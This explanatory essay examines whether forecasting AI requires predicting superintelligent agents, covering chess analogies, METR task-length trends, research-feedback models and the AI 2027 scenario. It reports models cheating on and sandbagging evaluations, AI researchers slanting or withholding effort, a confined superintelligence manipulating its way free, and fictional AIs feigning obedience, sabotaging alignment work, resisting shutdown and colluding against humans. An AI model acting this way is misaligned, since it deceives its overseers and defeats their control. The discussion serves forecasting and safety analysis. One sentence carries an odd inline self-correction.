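# Does forecasting AI progress require reasoning about distant superintelligences?

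## What it takes to predict an agent smarter than the forecaster

AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what results. Much of this work resembles forecasting for solar panels or jet engines, where people measure past progress and extrapolate. But unlike those technologies, some AI systems may pursue goals, and may become better at pursuing them than the forecasters are. Predicting the future would then partly require predicting how a smarter agent would shape it.

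Three activities raise this problem to different degrees. Someone who forecasts the technology can often ignore it, at least for a while, because they can extend a curve of test scores without a view on what the system wants. Someone who plans a successor (a later AI system that an existing AI designs, trains or approves) has to rely on the choices of something more capable than the planner. Someone who assesses the risk from AI has to consider motives from the start, because they must ask what a powerful system would do if its goals differed from its designers' intentions. It is much less clear whether any of them must also think about superintelligences in remote parts of the universe, or about ones that may never exist.

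### Agents, superintelligences and "local" forecasts

An agent here is any system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it pursues goals, however the system works inside. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrate it with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The bear may have no such belief, but the description still helps an observer guess what bears will do as the climate changes.

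A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a stricter definition, requiring the machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. The clearest examples of people predicting a superhuman player come from board games, but a chess program meets neither definition, however well it plays.

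A forecast can be local in time, if it concerns systems that people may build in the next few years, or local in causal reach, if it concerns systems that will physically interact with us. A superintelligence in another part of the universe counts as distant because it is not local in causal reach. The same is true of one that controls our world from outside, for instance by running it as a simulation. A hypothetical superintelligence may never exist, and in some arguments its existence depends on what people do now.

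"Local" also has a looser sense, which concerns detail. A coarse model predicts an agent's likely results or general tendencies without modeling its reasoning, while a detailed model predicts what a particular agent would decide in a particular situation. The coarse model is more local in this sense because it relies on things anyone can observe, such as track records and outcomes, and doesn't require the forecaster to reconstruct the agent's thinking.

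### The story Vinge could not write

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into this problem in his fiction. After his story "Bookworm, Run!" he had in mind a more important sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, opens with this anecdote. An author can easily say that a character is a genius, but if the character needs a brilliant plan, the author has to think of it.

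The statistician I. J. Good had meanwhile given a reason to expect such minds outside fiction. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

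In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have to discard their models of the world once greater-than-human intelligence arrived. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Writers who extrapolated honestly, he thought, were already feeling "an opaque wall across the future". According to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first stated the idea in print, less fully, in an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983.

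Yet Vinge himself made predictions about superhuman machines. Elsewhere in the essay he argues that nobody could safely confine one. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than the reader does. Over some years of the reader's time, the reader would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about their release. Vinge does not say what the advice would be, and he doesn't need to in order to predict the escape.

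Vinge's example is fairly mild, since the prisoner is an ordinary mind sped up, which he calls "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be different in kind. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*), by a score of 3.5 to 2.5 (*Chess and Informatics*, lecture). Anyone who could have predicted exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have predicted its moves exactly. This illustrates Vinge's principle, which says that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent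 one.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says the principle applies only when the domain is too complicated for perfect play and the predictor works without a machine's help. Noughts and crosses fails the first condition, since any careful person can play it perfectly and no superhuman player is possible. A reader commenting under the entry questions the second condition. In principle, someone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations with pencil and paper, though the reader admits that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Vinge's principle therefore limits what a forecaster can foresee unaided and in time to use it, and somebody with a copy of the system and a fast computer is in a better position.

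The programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win, and they had grounds to think it would often succeed. Vingean uncertainty means being surer of the outcome a smarter agent will bring about than of the actions it will take. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, imagines visiting a city he doesn't know, where a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that the car will end up at the airport.

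Someone can know the end of a process without knowing its steps, as Arbital illustrates with a chess example. On some turn Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a forecaster who knows little chess gives each of them a 5% chance. Exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, so the forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. If Deep Blue is replaced by RandomBlue, which picks its move at random from the forecaster's own distribution, the forecaster must again give each move 5%. The two forecasts are identical for every move, but nobody who understood the set-up would bet on RandomBlue to beat Kasparov.

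Suppose exactly one of the 20 moves in this position preserves a win, and Deep Blue is strong enough to find it, but the forecaster has no idea which it is. The forecaster still gives each move a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's choice. Yet Deep Blue is certain to play the winning move, while RandomBlue plays it one time in 20. Over ten such positions in a row, Deep Blue preserves the win every time, while RandomBlue's chance of doing so is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion.

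The forecaster's probabilities for the moves leave out the link between how good a move is and whether it is played. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play and see which moves win, and then the move forecasts would differ too. Real forecasters can't do this, so their beliefs about the result contain information that their beliefs about the moves do not.

The contrast also affects how to interpret a surprising move. A forecaster who gives every move 5% finds them all equally surprising, but a stronger forecaster might give 60% to an obvious capture and 1% to a strange queen retreat. If Deep Blue then retreats the queen, it must have rated the retreat above the capture, because it plays the move it rates highest. The capture may have been worse than it looked. But because the forecaster gave the retreat such low odds, it is more likely that the retreat is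 far better than the forecaster saw, and anyone playing against Deep Blue should now expect to do worse.

If RandomBlue makes the same retreat, it has randomly selected a move that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being chosen. A random choice is not evidence of whether the move is good, so the forecaster still thinks it is a poor move, and RandomBlue's opponent can expect to win sooner.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), which contains an earlier version of RandomBlue, pointed out that the result is also predictable when an opponent moves completely at random, even though the moves aren't. The random player loses, and the odder its moves, the surer one becomes that it will. So a forecaster can't tell from surprising moves alone whether to raise or lower their estimate of a player's chances. They also need a prior belief about the player's skill, which in Deep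 Blue's case came from knowledge of its design and its earlier games.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that it is remarkable to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One observed that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, though nobody can calculate its bounces, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. Another replied that a forecaster could work out where the ball ends up from the odds of every bounce, but to predict the winner of Kasparov's game would need to know that he is trying to win, as well as the odds of each of his moves. A harder objection to dismiss is that predictable ends with unpredictable means are normal for anything that steers towards a target, clever or not. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep the room near 20 degrees, but nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather. This objection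 seems right, and it makes the method less mysterious without weakening it.

(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The objection is sound, and it removes some of the mystery without harming the method.")

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) measured how well four top grandmasters could predict the moves of AlphaZero, a superhuman Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers picked positions that required ideas missing from human games and asked the grandmasters for the best move. The grandmasters matched AlphaZero's choice in 0, 33, 25 and 38% of the puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, they scored 42, 58, 42 and 44% respectively on new puzzles built on the same ideas.

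Each player saw only 12 or 16 puzzles a round, so the rise from 38 to 44% is a single extra puzzle, and the rounds may have differed in difficulty. The positions were also deliberately hard. Still, some of the best players alive missed most of the moves at first, though they would have needed no training to forecast who would win a match. Study seems to have narrowed the gap without closing it.

### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

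In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns Vinge's principle into an impossibility claim. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that no person can accurately predict its decisions.

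The proof establishes less than the paper's title suggests. If nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, each forecaster must fail to predict at least one, but might still predict most of them, including the important ones. For example, a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it is in check with only one legal reply, despite being a much weaker player. The proof also considers only a person working alone, not one helped by another machine.

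Yampolskiy words his conclusion with some care. He denies that anyone can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions, even knowing the system's final goals, and he allows that statistical predictions can beat chance. What the argument excludes is a detailed model that is right every time. Coarse models survive, and Yampolskiy collects several examples:

- The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that its values would largely fix what the world came to look like, so that a forecaster could work from a short list of plausible values.
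- The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed working by exclusion, using the laws of physics to strike out possibilities.
- Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules. They found that some systems with no shortcut to their exact future still allow predictions of their large-scale behaviour.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a newer impossibility result that works differently. It considers any program that reads an agent's description and always answers "safe" or "unsafe". One can construct an agent that runs this program on itself and then does the opposite: it makes only safe requests if the verdict is "unsafe", and a dangerous one if the verdict is "safe". The program is therefore wrong about that agent. The construction doesn't depend on intelligence, so even a very simple agent would do. The result rules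 out a checker that is right about every possible agent, but a checker could still be right about every agent that people actually build.

### Where the chess case stops helping

Everyone knew that Deep Blue was built to win at chess. Its programmers had written the criterion by which it chose moves, and the rules of chess define a win. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goal. If a forecaster doesn't know an agent's goal, predicting that it will probably succeed is almost uninformative, because the forecaster can't specify what it will succeed at.

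Bellot and colleagues quantify the loss. They call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its decisions in a new situation, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects its usual patients. It then has to choose for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the observer's evidence is compatible with any preference for the second treatment over the first from −0.4 to +0.8. Because that range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though the AI is competent and its goal is known.

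Suppose next that the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient. The range then widens to between −0.64 and +0.82. If the observer can assume nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, the range is the full −1 to +1, and past behaviour gives no guidance. One proposed way round this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

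Chess is also a closed world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. An agent acting in the wider world has no such limit on its options, some of which may depend on facts the forecaster doesn't know. Yudkowsky suggests that an eleventh-century householder shown a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a room. A forecaster in that position may still predict the outcome correctly if the agent's goal is clear, but will be poor at predicting which safeguards would stop the agent.

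With Deep Blue, a forecaster knew which agent to predict, needed to know only who would win, and had the machine close at hand with a record of earlier games. Other forecasts about AI may lack these advantages. The agent may be a system now in training, a successor nobody has designed, or one of countless minds that might exist somewhere. The forecaster may need to predict only its general tendencies, or its decision in one exact case. And the further away the agent is, the less anyone can observe of its goals or past behaviour. We should therefore ask of any such forecast which agent the forecaster must predict, in what detail, and how far away it is.

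## Extending a measured trend: METR's task lengths

The forecasts that rely least on guesses about goals extend a curve of past results. The best-known curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The curve tracks the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete, and forecasters extend it to estimate when AI will be able to do a month's or a year's work unaided.

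### How METR measures task length

METR begins by timing people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had people with relevant expertise attempt tasks from two existing collections and 66 new, shorter ones. METR paid them extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's review of the same title. People failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. People who failed would presumably have needed longer, so the method probably understates the length of hard tasks.

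Models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (x/H)^b)

where x is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is exactly one half when x equals H. If H is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which in this example would be 15 minutes. The horizon describes how long the work takes people, and the model itself may finish much faster.

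In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much stronger models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and similar models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months.

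The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Extending the curve

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, its length after t months is

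H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon today and d is the doubling time in months. Taking a 40-hour week as H0 and 3.6 months as d, the horizon a year later is 40 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 400 hours, which is ten work weeks. After two years it is about 4,000 hours, or two working years. With the older doubling time of seven months, the same start gives only 130 hours after one year and 430 after two.

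This formula has no term for what an AI wants. The trend depends on the engineers, investors and chip designers who kept it going, but forecasters could leave out their motives because their combined effect was fairly steady.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviews one such forecast from January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by November the frontier was near the top of Cotra's range. The extrapolation correctly assumed exponential growth but used too long a doubling time.

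An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, correctly gave the new growth rate as tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That slowdown had not happened by November.

The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to separate the strongest models. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, getting from the low end of that interval to the high end takes 13 months.

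Each doubling of task length may also not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens any claim that AI is getting better at a constant rate, but it doesn't invalidate a forecast of task length.

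METR's tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons projected on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so adding a fixed delay to METR's curve would not turn it into an accurate forecast of real research work. If the ratio stayed at 33, the delay would be constant at five doublings, or about 18 months.

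### Models that cheat on the test

A model's behavior can distort the curve even when the forecaster ignores the model's goals. In June 2026 METR said it could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. At the trend's rate of growth, it would take more than 16 months to get from the lowest figure to the highest.

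Capable models may also deliberately underperform on evaluations, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns. The report describes improved monitors for catching this. To correct for either behaviour, the forecaster needs a coarse model of whether the system under test tries to do the task and whether it tries honestly. METR can rerun that system and read its transcripts, so this is still about as local as a prediction about an agent can be.

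Another measure largely avoids the problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning. They usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's private test code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began resolving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on this number, and to stop at each limit until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough.

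Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports. Companies could also change a model's measured loss by changing how they train it or how they format the test. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

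The first of these objections matters most for forecasting. A model's conduct has relatively little effect on its perplexity because developers measure perplexity before they train the model to carry out tasks. But a growing share of what AI systems can do comes from that later training, so forecasters can't avoid the effects of agents' conduct by measuring only the earlier stage.

### When AIs do the research

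The forecast also involves agents when AIs help produce the trend. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a way to track how much of the company's research its models do. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic made the estimate. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Led" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and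 a person supervises. No work reached AL5, but over 90% involved at least close collaboration with AI.

The estimate therefore relies on Claude's judgment of Claude. It also gives forecasters only two data points to extend. If the February figure was 1%, a straight line through the points reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches 92%.

The share of work that AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. METR studied speed directly, using Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues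 put this about five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027* and now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers during 2027. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### The feedback model

Whether this help leads to runaway progress depends on how research responds to labour. The standard model, borrowed from the economics of innovation, uses a software level A, which is how much an AI company can get out of a given amount of computing power. A grows at the proportional rate

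g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work side by side duplicate some of each other's effort. The exponent β describes how much harder new improvements become once people have found the easy ones.

If humans do all the research and their number stays fixed, g falls as A rises. But if AIs do nearly all of it, better software also means more labour, since the same chips can run more AI researchers. Suppose L is proportional to A, so that L = kA. Substituting this gives

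g = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next three take about 6.1, 4.6 and 3.5 months. The sum of all the doubling times, continued forever, is about 33 months, so the model predicts infinite progress in under three years. With the two exponents swapped, the next three doublings take about 10.6, 13.9 and 18.4 months. These values are only illustrative, and a small error in estimating either exponent could change which case the model predicts.

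No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions normally slow such growth into an S-shaped curve long before that point, and that nobody knows where they will set in for AI research. The simple model leaves out some of these frictions, such as the computing power that experiments need. It also assumes that AI labour has almost completely replaced human labour, which was not yet true at Anthropic in August.

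### Can forecasters treat AI researchers as labour?

The model includes the number of AIs doing research but not their motives. That works if the AIs do the work people assign them. A forecaster then needs to know no more about their motives than an economist does about those of a workforce.

If the AIs withhold a fixed share of their effort, progress slows but the condition for acceleration stays the same. With λ at 0.8, AIs that withhold half their effort cut the growth rate to 57% of what it would otherwise be, at every level of A. But an AI that holds back for a reason may hold back more as it becomes more capable, or only on research that would help people control it. If the share of effort the AIs contribute falls in proportion to A^(−q), L grows only as A^(1−q), and acceleration requires λ(1−q) to be greater than β. In the example above, acceleration stops once q reaches 0.5. To estimate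 q, a forecaster needs some idea of the AIs' goals.

Slanted work is harder to notice. AI researchers might do everything they are asked but favour designs or training data that suit their own aims. A could then grow just as the model predicts, so the capability forecast would be correct even though a forecast of the resulting systems' behaviour would be wrong.

Some evidence exists about how AIs behave at work, but it doesn't settle this. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made in August. But the monitoring screens for dangerous actions, and an AI that just tries less hard may never take one. Forecasters need a rough model here of AIs already working inside the company, and nothing so far requires them to consider a distant superintelligence.

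### What trend forecasts can support

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods for the RAND Corporation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report that language models largely drafted under human direction. They think trends in computing power, investment and the returns to scale help predict AI progress. But few forecasts of advanced AI have come due, so nobody can yet say how well calibrated the methods are. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. In one survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

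Genewein and colleagues add that errors compound. They estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade. If the true rate were fivefold a year, growth over the decade would be about a thousand times smaller, so a median forecast for ten years ahead may be of little use for decisions.

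Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to plan for several scenarios and to agree in advance which observations should make them reconsider. One observation they suggest is AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. If METR's trend holds, the 50% horizon will pass two work weeks around March 2027, though they may have meant AI that succeeds more than half the time. Another is the automation of more than half of AI research. Anthropic has already passed that point if collaboration with AI counts as automation, but is only about halfway there if the AI has to lead the work.

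## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: forecasts with and without AI goals

A forecast of task lengths can leave out what AIs want because it covers only what they can do. Two forecasts published in April 2025 also covered what would happen next, and they treated AI goals in opposite ways. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which the goals of a few AI systems determine humanity's future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to spread through society roughly as electricity did, and they made almost no use of AI goals in their forecast.

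### Where the story turns on what an AI wants

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. For the period up to the end of 2026, the authors relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The AIs' goals start to matter in the story in 2027, once AIs do most of the research.

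In AI 2027, OpenBrain gives its models a written list of goals and rules called the Spec. A model first learns to predict text, and so to imitate many kinds of author. More training then fixes it in the role of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Problems arise during long practice on difficult tasks. Graders can check whether code runs, but for much of the work they can't tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest, so training rewards both. The model also picks up useful habits, such as gathering knowledge and resources. At first it gathers them in order to be a good assistant. But working back to that purpose each time uses computing power, so training removes the reasoning and keeps the habit, and the model ends up pursuing knowledge and resources for their own sake.

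By September 2027 this process has produced Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. It wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Individual copies don't mind stopping, since it happens to them all the time, but the collective wants to keep running for much the same reasons that human organisations try to survive.

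In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape because it has more to gain by staying. If it keeps appearing obedient, OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself instead of to the Spec. Agent-4 then faces the alignment problem its makers faced, because it has a jumble of drives and doesn't know which of them are its real goals. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, it postpones the question by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

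This step requires few assumptions about Agent-4's goals. Whatever Agent-4 eventually decides it wants, it will be better placed to get it if a powerful ally has gathered resources and removed threats. This is instrumental convergence applied to the next generation of AI. AI 2027 could be wrong about most of Agent-4's drives and still be right about Agent-5, as long as Agent-4 has long-range aims of some kind that conflict with the Spec.

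The humans catch Agent-4. When they add noise to its copies, their performance on some alignment tasks improves, which suggests that Agent-4 had been subtly sabotaging the work. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to stop and investigate in the slowdown ending. Agent-4's goals are the same in both endings, so the largest fork in the story depends on how two committee members vote.

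*AI 2027* again relies on the AIs' goals when the American and Chinese systems bargain. In the race ending, both systems are misaligned, though their goals differ somewhat. They make a secret deal against the humans and jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which people on both sides take for a peace treaty. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal, and the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, approaches it without the knowledge of its Chinese masters. The two divide up the resources of space according to their relative power, and Safer-4 gets most of them. Because neither trusts the other, they agree to replace their chips with new ones that can only run an AI built to enforce the deal.

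Instrumental convergence is not enough to predict the deal between the AIs. Two AIs that each want as many resources as possible have as much reason to fight as to trade. To predict a deal, the forecaster must also assume that both sides would lose more from war than from a compromise, and that each can check which chips the other is installing. The slowdown ending also depends on DeepCent-2's preferences. It cares so little about Earth that it would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of space. An AI with some attachment to the Chinese state would have made a different deal, and the forecast would probably not include China's bloodless revolution of 2030.

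AI 2027 compares predicting a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, which is the difficulty Vinge had with his unwritten story. It partly avoids this difficulty by having Agent-5 win over officials through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and it notes that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario uses moves that a human could think of and assumes that a superintelligence would do at least as well. This is a reasonable way to argue that Agent-5 could succeed, but it gives much less support for predictions of what Agent-5 would do or what it would be trying to achieve.

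### How sure the authors were about goals

Kokotajlo (2025) sets out the team's views separately in *AI Goals Forecast*, which lists six kinds of goal that Agent-3, the predecessor of Agent-4, might have. It might follow the Spec, what its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might want the reward signal itself. It might pursue proxies, things that correlated with reward in training, which Kokotajlo takes to include instrumentally convergent goals such as power and knowledge. The last category covers everything else, including roles picked up from science fiction and conclusions the AI reaches by moral reasoning.

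He illustrates proxies with an experiment on a small neural network that learned to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the network went past it to the corner. Getting the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward in every training maze, so the scores couldn't show which goal the network had learned.

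Three of the authors then estimated the probability that each kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Their estimates can add up to more than 100% because an AI may have several goals.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
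| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed together | 40% | 90% | 80% |

These are guesses, and Kokotajlo describes the group as "extremely uncertain". He and Thomas Larsen worked on the same scenario, but one of them thought reward itself was ten times as likely to be a prominent goal as the other did. The difference matters to the plot because an AI that cared only about its score on the current task would have little reason to spend months shaping its successor's loyalties.

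All three gave a probability of at least 80% that an AI would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to a company that maximises profit but would drop everything to help if a disaster struck in front of it. Nobody could learn of that second goal from the company's accounts in a normal year. If AIs are like this, a long record of good behaviour at work is weak evidence about what they would do with unusual power, whether for or against the pessimist's prediction.

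The AI 2027 team had to choose goals for the scenario's AIs, and gave Agent-3 a heavily distorted version of the Spec and Agent-4 a set of proxies and convergent goals. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. Agent-4's motives are therefore best read as one example from a wide distribution. The table better shows what the team believed.

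### The scenario against events

By late 2026, the AI 2027 scenario was ahead of events on one measure and behind on another. AI 2027 forecast that AI would make algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, twice as fast with the latest version of Agent-1, and three times as fast with Agent-2 in January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI had made overall progress there about 1.8 times as fast. AI 2027's figures cover only algorithms, and it assumes that growth in computing power accounts for about half of all progress. An overall speed-up of 1.8 therefore corresponds to 2.6 for algorithms, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8. That would put Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario, as Lifland and colleagues also concluded.

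The comparison is imprecise. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration throughout METR's range, the same conversion matches the low end to early 2026 in AI 2027's story and the high end to March 2027, when Agent-3 arrives.

AI 2027 has AIs completing software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. On METR's latest trend, the tasks AIs can complete with even 50% reliability will by then be only about two work weeks long. The authors said they were unsure how long these tasks would need to be before AIs could automate coding. If research really is speeding up this much while AIs are still limited to short tasks, they may have set the requirement too high.

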